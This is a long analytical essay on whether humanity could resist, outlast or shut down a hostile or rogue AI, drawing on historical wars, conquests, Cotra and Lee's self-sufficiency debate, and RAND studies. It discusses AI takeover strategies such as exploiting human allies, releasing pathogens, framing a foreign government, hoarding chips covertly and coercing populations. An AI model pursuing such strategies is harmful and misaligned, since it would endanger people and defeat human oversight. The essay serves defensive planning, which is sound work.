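People might never get a copy of a rival AI to study. They would have a better chance with a guardian, since its developers could run copies in isolation and search for weaknesses before handing over control. They would have to do this early and keep the results from the guardian, which might otherwise correct the weaknesses, and an AI that recognised the test might behave differently during it. Unlike a superintelligence, KataGo can't reason in general terms about why it keeps losing. A person can explain the ring trick to a beginner in a few minutes, so a superintelligence that lost to something similar once would probably not lose to it again.

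Leela and the Go attacker both became much more dangerous by training against a model of their opponent. In a conflict between people and an AI, the AI would have the better model of its opponent. It could learn about human mistakes from a vast written record, and a guardian would also have watched officials and engineers at work for years. People would know much less about how the AI made its decisions.

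### Wars that the weaker side won

War is closer to the real question because armies can deceive each other, recruit and invent new weapons. *How the Weak Win Wars*, a 2001 article by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, opens with the 1974 boxing match in which Muhammad Ali let George Foreman tire himself out punching and then knocked him out in the eighth round. Arreguín-Toft later expanded the article into a book about two centuries of wars in which one side had roughly ten times the power of the other.

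The French Ministry of Defence's reading note, *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), reproduces the book's results by half-century. The weaker side won 11.8% of the wars between 1800 and 1849, 20.5% between 1850 and 1899, 34.9% between 1900 and 1949, and 51.2% between 1950 and 1999. Over the whole period, the weaker side won about 29% of 198 wars.

Arreguín-Toft explains the pattern by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, as in a conventional battle. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and make an occupation slow and costly. The stronger side usually wins when both use the same approach, but the weaker side wins more than 60% of the time when they use opposite approaches.

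According to the book's summary, this helps explain why the United States won its war in Afghanistan in a few months, while the Soviet Union had lost there after ten years. But the Taliban retook the country in 2021 as American forces left, so the American war better illustrates how a weak side can win by outlasting a strong one.

When the weaker side wins a war, it usually does so by persuading the stronger side to withdraw, as North Vietnam did with the United States. An AI that wanted to take over the world would be the weaker side early in the conflict, but it couldn't win that way, because people would have nowhere to withdraw to. It would have to destroy their ability to resist or get them to surrender, and the record of guerrilla victories is weak evidence that a small force can do either.

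If the AI became the stronger side, people would be the guerrillas. Many governments have abandoned wars because voters were tired of the casualties or wanted to spend the money on something else. A hostile AI would have no voters and might not care about losing replaceable machines. It might never lose the will to fight, and outlasting the stronger side's will is the most common way for a weak side to win. People in a remote refuge might still survive without winning.

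### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, examined conquests by small forces in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized some of the most important Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, with forces of one or two thousand. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not enormously so. An AI with a moderate advantage might therefore be able to take over from a small base.

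Disease and local allies helped the Spanish considerably in the Americas. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 with heavy losses. Smallpox then swept through the city, and he returned with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other places that hated Aztec rule. Most of the army that captured the capital was indigenous. When Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. After readers emphasized the role of disease, Kokotajlo added that conquests like these may need chaos and disruption.

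Afonso is the better case for the capability-gap argument because disease gave Europeans no great advantage around the Indian Ocean. He relied on heavily armed ships, and he too had local help, including from a privateer named Timoji at Goa. But he took ports that controlled trade and did not conquer the great inland states. An AI that similarly seized a few data centres, chip factories or shipping routes would have a great deal of power but still be far from ruling the world.

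All three cases are famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Kokotajlo's examples show that a small force can win, but not how often that happens.

The Spanish conquests suggest that skill is especially valuable when it can turn other people's resources against them. Cortés didn't have to bring an army as large as the Aztecs', because their enemies supplied the soldiers. An AI could look for similar allies among governments, companies and individuals who thought they would gain from its success. It might also release a pathogen deliberately, where the Spanish had carried one by accident. An AI would have a harder task than Cortés did if people were healthy and reasonably united when it appeared, but during a pandemic or a war between great powers it might find conditions more like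 those in Peru in 1532.

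## Whether an AI could keep running without people

A hostile AI would at first depend on the people it was fighting, because they run the power stations that supply its chips and the factories that make new ones. AI Impacts argues that if everyone suddenly died, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of human defeat, an AI in an economy anything like today's would probably not survive either.

An AI that understood that it depended on people would have a reason to keep at least some of them alive until it could manage without them. This could give people power over it only if they were also able to stop working.

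### What would fail, and when

Without people, an AI would lose its electricity first. Data centres typically keep enough generator fuel for a day or two, and after that they depend on the grid. Power stations need crews, fuel and spare parts, and the factories that make the parts need crews and suppliers of their own. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would last unattended, but large parts of it would probably fail within days or weeks.

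Chips would last longer. According to AI Impacts, a GPU, the type of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years. Suppose an AI could keep the power on and had equal numbers of chips of every age up to six years, and each chip failed after exactly six years. It would lose a sixth of the original number every year and have none left after six years. Running the chips cooler or storing some as spares would delay this, but eventually the AI would need new ones.

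Making new chips is the hardest part. The supply chain is among the most complicated ever built, and the few companies that can do each step are scattered across the world. Much of what their engineers know is not written down. They learned it from older colleagues and years of practice, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

A superintelligence might work all this out for itself. AI Impacts accepts that, but points out that the AI could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them. If it killed everyone first, its whole future would depend on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the AI would still need the skill to use them, just as a person needs more than good hands to play the violin.

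The AI could do its testing beforehand, but people would then have a better chance of noticing, since it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. One reader complained that the essay never seriously considers the problem from the AI's side and so overstates obstacles that an AI could partly remove. The complaint seems right about the details. For example, an AI could hoard spare chips for years under cover of an ordinary business.

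The argument also holds only if the AI cares about the future. An AI with no long-term goals might kill everyone and then stop working, as some murderers then kill themselves. But such an AI would have less reason to seek power. An AI with long-term goals that depends on people to keep running has a reason to wait before killing them, but only until it can do their work itself.

### Self-sufficient AI

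In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, introduced the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that would survive the sudden death of every human. Surviving here means that "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

To grow indefinitely, the AIs would at a minimum have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. They could make more copies for a while by rewriting their software to need less computing, but when those savings ran out they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for exhausted materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

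An AI could fail Cotra's test and still be very dangerous. If it could maintain itself for thirty years but never grow, it would fail the test, yet it could outlast the supplies in almost any refuge where people were sheltering from it.

Whether AIs are self-sufficient depends on what people have let them do as well as on what they can do. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but people had kept that job for themselves. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots before the power failed, though Cotra allows that it might find an ingenious way around this. People can therefore postpone self-sufficiency by keeping some of the work, but Cotra doubts that they will. She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate once AIs can handle every step of their own production, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks delaying them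 by no more than a couple of years.

She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She also warns against treating the time before then as safe, because AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did some of the physical work. Depending on people gives an AI a much stronger reason not to kill everyone than not to rule them.

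### Bodies or minds

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. In his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases much of this on watching robots take longer than expected. Six years earlier, he had visited a university campus to see delivery robots from the company Starship, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee can't point to any missing breakthrough that held them back. His best guess is that they spread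 slowly because engineers had to make them more reliable, people had to maintain them, and profits were thin.

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots have inadequate bodies, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can walk and even dance fairly easily, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. One answer is that robots may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars, for example, make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

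Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies. If so, an AI wouldn't have to wait for factories to build better bodies. New software could make the robots already in warehouses and laboratories useful within days, so people planning a backup might get very little warning.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that AI models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was surprisingly good at directing a robot's gripper to exact positions. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it briefly led a robotics benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. The same month, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, described a physical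 humanoid robot that tidied a kitchen it had never seen. Astra made the decisions and used ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers.

In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

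These failures seem to support Lee, although the test can't show whether the problem was the robot's hands or the models controlling them. One way to check would be to have a skilled person operate the same simulated robot. If the person could load the dishwasher, the hands would be good enough and the problem would be the models.

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a model that turns instructions and camera images into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Humanoid robots running it sorted loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

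This was a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the speed of the line. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, and errors are independent, the robot would complete a run of 50 brackets without an error only about 13% of the time (0.96^50). A car plant can tolerate that because someone is there to pick up what the robot drops.

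Success also varied a lot between tasks. In laboratory tests reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, up from 0% for the previous model. It took down a hanging mug 75% of the time, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0%. The improvement probably matters more than the 52% in judging whether robots' clumsiness will keep people necessary.

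Astra also pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and Williams reports that it is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot it sent to mend a broken power line would need a working data centre and a network connection, both of which might depend on that line. A smaller model on the robot could take over if the connection failed, but it would have to be good enough to finish the repair.

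### How many robots

Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, it would be right simply to extend the trend. Take 10,000 robots a year, her figure for current production, as the starting point. Output after n years is then

10,000 × 2^n,

and the total built by the end of that year is

10,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1).

| Years from the start | Built that year | Built in all |
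|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 630,000 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 20.5 million |
| 13 | 81.9 million | 163.8 million |
| 16 | 655 million | 1.3 billion |

Lee thinks an AI that ran society by telling people what to do would need tens of millions of them, and the total passes 20 million in year ten. He talks about 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots for replacing people altogether. The total passes 100 million in year 13 and a billion in year 16.

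Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to that many robots, so annual doubling is well within what he considers possible. He thinks the prototype doesn't exist yet, whereas Cotra thinks today's humanoids may count, given better minds.

Production has overtaken the starting figure, though it is unclear by how much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research found that more than 22,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports an even higher Chinese estimate.

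By Counterpoint's count, output is already about 44,000 robots a year, which moves everything in the table about two years closer. If output kept quadrupling every year, it would pass 10 million a year in four years. But growth from a small base seldom stays that fast, and few of these robots do anything an AI would need. According to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together roughly 4,000 robots in half a year.

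The table also counts every robot ever built, including broken ones. Lee stresses repair for this reason. He gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. While production doubles every year, about half of all robots are less than a year old, so it makes little difference whether they last five years or fifteen. But if they lasted only a week and nobody repaired them, the 10.2 million robots built in year ten would provide only about 200,000 working robots at any one time.

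Humanoid robots might not be the main way factories automate. Lee expects it to stay cheaper for companies to bolt a specialised machine to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts, free it when it jams and fix it when it breaks. Machines could then do 95 to 99% of the work and people would still be essential. Lee therefore regards humanoids as the warning sign. Very large numbers of cheap, reliable ones would change his mind even if their hands were bad, because factories could redesign their machines with bigger knobs.

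Cotra would also track how many people each stage of AI production still needs, from the mines to the power stations. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, but as far as she knows nobody has counted them. A count seems cheap for a government to commission, and it would show how long people had before AIs could do without them.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An AI with enough robots would still need to know what to do with them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something like the right settings for one machine and what goes wrong with other settings.

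Cotra suggests two ways AIs could learn to do the work of people in chip factories. Demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, so training AIs to do its workers' jobs would be profitable, and AIs may have learned those jobs by the time they need to do them without people. Or AIs may become so good at learning in general that they can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable but is less sure that automation would provide them. He supposes that most routine work in these factories is already automated, and that people are there to deal with machines that break in unfamiliar ways.

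How much this unwritten knowledge protects people depends on whether an AI tries to learn chip-making before or after killing them. An AI that killed everyone first would have to learn while its existing chips wore out. If it kept people alive, it could take its time and ask the experts questions. The unwritten knowledge therefore gives an AI a strong reason not to attack early, but it would hardly hinder one that was willing to wait.

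It also matters less if the AI can use human workers. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks something like this could be possible in principle a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the 1% of the work that its machines can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra replied that she was imagining millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing what the robots couldn't, but Lee still thought thousands were too few.

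The fewer workers an AI needs, the easier it would be to find them. Ten million people is about one in 800 of the world's population, and a thousand is one in eight million. Cotra observes that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough. AI Impacts considers it much harder to control everyone with the relevant skills, since they live all over the world and have different loyalties. An AI might overcome that difficulty by threatening whole populations, as in the scenario where it kills 1% of humanity to make the rest obey.

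An AI might not need to coerce people. They already build data centres for wages, and few of them ask what the computers are for. Giving workers instructions through an earpiece would also make anyone who refused easier to replace. Grid engineers have some bargaining power because hardly anyone else can do their job, but an AI that could talk any healthy adult through a repair could replace them within hours. People could therefore lose much of their power to refuse well before robots could do the work.

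### Rebuilding from scraps

An AI that killed everyone too early might still recover. In an online debate, one participant imagined that everyone had suddenly died, leaving a single AI, as clever as John von Neumann, running on one chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it could control remotely. The robots would scavenge more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and would build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels last about thirty years. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain many more. The participant thought these chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust.

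Eventually the AI would need to make chips, but it could use a simpler method than people do. One existing technique draws the pattern on each chip with a beam of electrons. The machines for this are very precise and much easier to build than today's leading chipmaking machines, but too slow for any company to use for mass production. An AI in no hurry could make up for some of that slowness by running warehouses full of them.

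The other side of the debate objected that the whole arrangement would break down first. Robots and chips depend on a working economy for parts, and generators would fail within weeks of the last human death. The objection about generators doesn't apply to a solar panel that never needed the grid, and once the critic understood that this was the assumption, they agreed that the AI could rebuild, painfully and slowly. (Many household panels shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could rewire one.)

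The question about the robots' own wear remains. Suppose that each robot builds b new ones a year and lasts L years before it is beyond repair. Their number grows only if

bL > 1.

A robot that lasts six months and builds another every four months leaves 1.5 successors on average, so the population grows. If each new robot takes eight months to build, the average is 0.75 and the robots die out. Nobody has built a robot that can make another from scrap, so this average is currently zero. A very clever AI might raise it, but it would have only two clumsy machines to work with and could not try again if both broke.

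Even if it succeeded, it would need about 22 doublings to get from two robots to ten million. That would take eleven years at six months per doubling, or about 45 years at two years per doubling, with the first solar panels failing long before the end. The story also depends on a genius-level AI that fits on one chip, but Astra is too big to run on a robot.

Rebuilding from scraps seems possible for a sufficiently advanced AI, but a poor plan if it had any alternative. An AI in this position would also be a very weak adversary. If any people had survived in a refuge, a few of them with hammers could destroy its two robots and solar panel, provided they found them in the early years.

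Cotra mentions that superintelligent AIs might avoid most of these problems by directing people and robots in laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks enough clever AIs would probably find some way, but it might take decades. If this technology came early, people couldn't use the number of humanoid robots in the world to judge how long they had.

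### When the guardian already does the work

Unlike an escaped rival, a guardian might already run the power stations and factories, because people would have put it in charge of them.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series that MIRI publishes as the writers' personal views, explains how this could happen without any plot. It describes two investment firms with equally good AIs. The first has a team check and understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the second does whatever its AI suggests. If the AIs are better traders than people, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. The same pressure applies wherever checking takes time, so the best AI available tends to end up running whatever it can run well, and the first AI strong enough to be dangerous is likely to have those jobs already.

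Going back gets harder with each step. In the essay's example, a hospital that adopts an AI goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a level everyone used to accept, but it would now mean 100 more deaths a week. People are reluctant to switch things off even when far less is at stake. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute.

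The essay's conclusion that "We can just shut it down" is not a real option is too strong as a general rule, since it describes what people tend to do when nobody has planned otherwise. The nuclear launch controls Sotos describes show that a government can put up with an expensive safeguard for decades when it takes the danger seriously. But that government knew clearly what a nuclear weapon would do, while a guardian's record would consist mainly of years of good service.

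Dependence protects people only while they do work that the AI needs and are able to refuse it. Let a be the time the AI could keep running if people stopped working for it, and h the time people could cope if the AI stopped working for them. A strike by the people is a credible threat when

h > a.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people still run the power stations in the guardian's first year, so a is three weeks. Most services could manage without the guardian for a year or more, so h is at least a year. People could win a strike against the guardian. Twenty years later, robots maintain the grid and make the spare parts, so a is five years. Staff at hospitals, water companies and food distributors no longer know how to manage without the guardian, so h is four days. Now the guardian can threaten to strike. This change involved no attack, and every step may have looked like an improvement.

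Somewhere in between, each side could ruin the other within a few weeks. That might be fairly stable, but it wouldn't last if the guardian kept taking on more work. Backups can slow this change in two ways. Grid engineers who can run essential services by hand raise *h*, and people who keep a necessary job for themselves keep *a* from rising.

The guardian's duties, however, would help it become able to run without people. To protect people from pandemics, it would have to keep the electricity and water on while workers were ill or in quarantine, so officials would have good reason to give it robots that can do the work. It could also test its abilities openly. AI Impacts's argument depends on people noticing an AI that practises running a grid or making chips, but nobody would be alarmed to see the guardian doing its job, and after ten years it would know that it could run the grid.

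People could respond by reserving for themselves one stage that the guardian could not quickly take over, such as the maintenance of power stations or the final assembly of chip-making machines. If the guardian had plenty of robots that were merely forbidden to enter power stations, it could send them in as soon as people stopped work. It could then still run for a very long time without people, and a strike would achieve little. A stage that needed equipment or skills the guardian had never had would offer more protection, though it would be difficult to keep the guardian from learning those skills while it advised the people who did the work. The workers would also need a way to find out that the guardian had turned hostile, or they would have no reason to stop.

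An automated economy would be dangerous even if the guardian stayed loyal. A rival that broke into the guardian's systems, or defeated it, could take over power stations, mines and chip factories that already ran without people. It would not need to hire or threaten anyone to run them, and it could skip the years of building that would otherwise give people time to act.

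## Whether people could stop an attack and run essential services by hand

A labor strike against the AI would work only if people could do without it for longer than it could do without them. Switching the AI off would pose a similar problem, because it would be running on computers, power lines and networks that people also use. They would need a way to shut those systems down and a way to live until it was safe to restart them.

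### Three emergency measures

People could stop an AI in a single data centre by cutting its power. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, considers a much harder case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to humanity and the US government. Vermeer examines three things the United States might do alone and at short notice: set off electromagnetic pulses from space, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

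The pulse would come from a nuclear warhead exploding at high altitude. It would induce high voltages in wires on the ground, which can disrupt or destroy the electronics connected to them. Where the pulse is strongest, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up about 500 volts. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment on long cables is especially vulnerable.

Nobody knows how much the pulse would harm an AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold, and the construction of large data centres may at least partly shield them. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

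The harm to people is much easier to predict. The pulses could cripple power grids and communications across whole countries, and they would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer considers the option viable only if the pulses damaged enough electronics, the United States had enough suitable weapons, nobody retaliated, and the attack did more harm to the AI than to people. The last condition is especially doubtful. An AI with shielded robots or stored copies might recover, while people would have lost the power and computers they needed to fight it, and engineers would have much less of the grid left to run.

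Shutting down the internet would leave the AI's existing copies running, but it might stop them from spreading and working together. Vermeer describes three ways to do it:

- The networks that make up the internet tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller ones.
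- The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the servers at its root. If they all shut down, stored copies of the directory would keep most things working for about a day.
- Crews could physically disconnect the cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, so some connections would survive.

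The directory is probably the easiest of these for the United States to attack, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so losing the directory might cut people off more thoroughly than it would the AI. Any of these measures could also disrupt banks, traffic control, industrial plants and the armed forces. People would then have to find and remove every copy of the AI without using the internet to coordinate.

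Governments often shut down the internet within their own borders. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reports 855 incidents in India and 149 in Myanmar. Protests are a common trigger. If many governments had agreed beforehand to cut their own connections in an emergency, a near-global shutdown might be more practical than Vermeer's version, in which the United States must act alone. Vermeer also thinks planning with other countries in advance would open up better options. But the fact that shutdowns work against protesters, who mostly can't build new routes, is only weak evidence that they would work against an AI.

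The remaining measure would use AI against AI. One version, which Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would presumably take processing power from people too. The designers could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

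The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that tracks down the rogue AI's copies and deletes them. It would have to be capable enough to win yet stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that may be impossible. Its advantage is that it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computers. People would be building it in a hurry and, in effect, giving it permission to break into any system.

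Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He thinks specialised AI is more promising than the other measures, though highly speculative, and that the lack of good options makes prevention more important.

His conclusion is limited in scope. He assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintenance, so people can't wait for its hardware to wear out. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of a network, because he is looking for something with global reach. Most human backups would provide local measures. His paper is good evidence that nobody has a worldwide off switch, but it provides little evidence about whether an inspection team could stop a rival still running on a few hundred rented processors.

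### Knowing who is attacking

Before people use any of these measures, they have to know that an AI is behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior US officials advising the president. Current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

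The story began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had started taking over factories. They hadn't communicated with anyone, and nobody knew what their goals were.

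The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they saw an act of war that called for a forceful response, partly to stop China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response.

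An AI could take advantage of this by leaving false evidence that pointed to a foreign government. A guardian that had turned hostile might not need false evidence, since officials would probably ask it to investigate.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was attacking. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but didn't know what should be on it or whether the government could carry out a coordinated shutdown. Their discussions suggested that computer-controlled machines need off switches and manual backups, and some thought the switches would have to be physical. By the second part of the story, they wanted backup systems for finance, food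 and health care, and one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. That judgement partly reflects the scenario, because its designers decided how far the AI had spread and nobody tested a backup against it. The uncertainty about what to unplug is more informative, because it concerns existing infrastructure that a government could examine before any attack.

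### How long people can leave things off

A government that knows what to unplug still has to keep it unplugged. Let s be the time that systems must stay off while people remove the AI from them, and let h be the time people can manage without those systems. A shutdown is usable only if

h > s.

As a made-up example, suppose a city needs ten days to remove the AI from the computers that run its water supply. If the water company can manage without them for only three days, the city has to switch them back on with the AI still inside. If the staff can work the valves and pumps by hand and test the water themselves, they might keep a reduced supply going for a month, which would give the technicians time to finish.

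Manual skill helps people stop an attack as well as endure one. A city that can't run its water by hand can't really shut off the computers that run it, even if the law allows a shutdown. If the AI knew that the city could last only three days without them, it could stay hidden for four and wait for people to turn everything back on. Skills that let people keep going indefinitely, even at a low level, are much better than a stockpile with a known end date.

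Manual operation is already part of policy thinking, though for more ordinary reasons. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect AI to complicated systems that already fail in unexpected ways. He recommends that infrastructure operators stay able to return to older or manual methods, even though this costs money and those methods are less efficient. He gives similar advice to individuals, who could keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach.

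Jackson presents resilience as a way to compete. In one illustration, a country gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower costs from AI accidents, and it eventually overtakes the rival. This argument for backups is useful because it doesn't require anyone to believe in a hostile superintelligence. Most of the measures also work when nobody knows who caused the trouble, a question that divided the players in the Robot Insurgency exercise.

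His paper also shows how much preparation a selective shutdown would need. A large data centre may run systems for many customers, and its operator may be unable to tell which system contains the misbehaving AI. Jackson warns that local officials and companies might not be able to work out what to switch off in time unless they have prepared together. Officials can cut the power to a building that is on fire, but they might lack clear authority to do so when an AI agent is disrupting the city's infrastructure from inside a working data centre.

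Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, including human extinction. His recommendations are a sensible response to faulty or mildly hostile AI, like the systems in the 2026 incidents. The best available evidence on whether manual methods would work against a stronger AI comes from attacks by people.

### Three recoveries

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had probably got in through deceptive emails as early as May 2014, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial systems. After about 19 months of preparation, they used the companies' own control systems to open breakers at more than 50 substations. They hit the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power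 Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016).

At one company, the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to an analysis by the security training organisation SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers also damaged equipment that the control rooms used to communicate with the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Technicians drove out and closed them by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

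More than two months later, the companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to Claims Journal. Workers had restored the electricity by hand long before anyone had fully repaired the computers, which is the purpose of this kind of backup.

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to work by hand for longer. On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through its network, scrambling files so that criminals could demand payment for restoring them. The company refused to pay, disconnected its plants from the network and switched many of them to manual operation. Staff worked from printed orders, and some retired employees came back because they remembered how to do the job without computers.

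The results varied widely across the company. Hydro's smelters kept producing with more manual work than usual. Its most affected division, which shapes aluminium into products such as window frames, was at about half its normal output after two days and 70 to 80% after a week, though one unit within it was still almost at a standstill. Making metal by hand was apparently easier than handling thousands of different customer orders without a computer. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $70 million.

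The shipping company Maersk, which Sotos mentions as a victim of systems denial, came closer to disaster. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, spread to Maersk and disabled its computers around the world. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. During those ten days, staff handled shipments manually, and volumes fell by only about 20%. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

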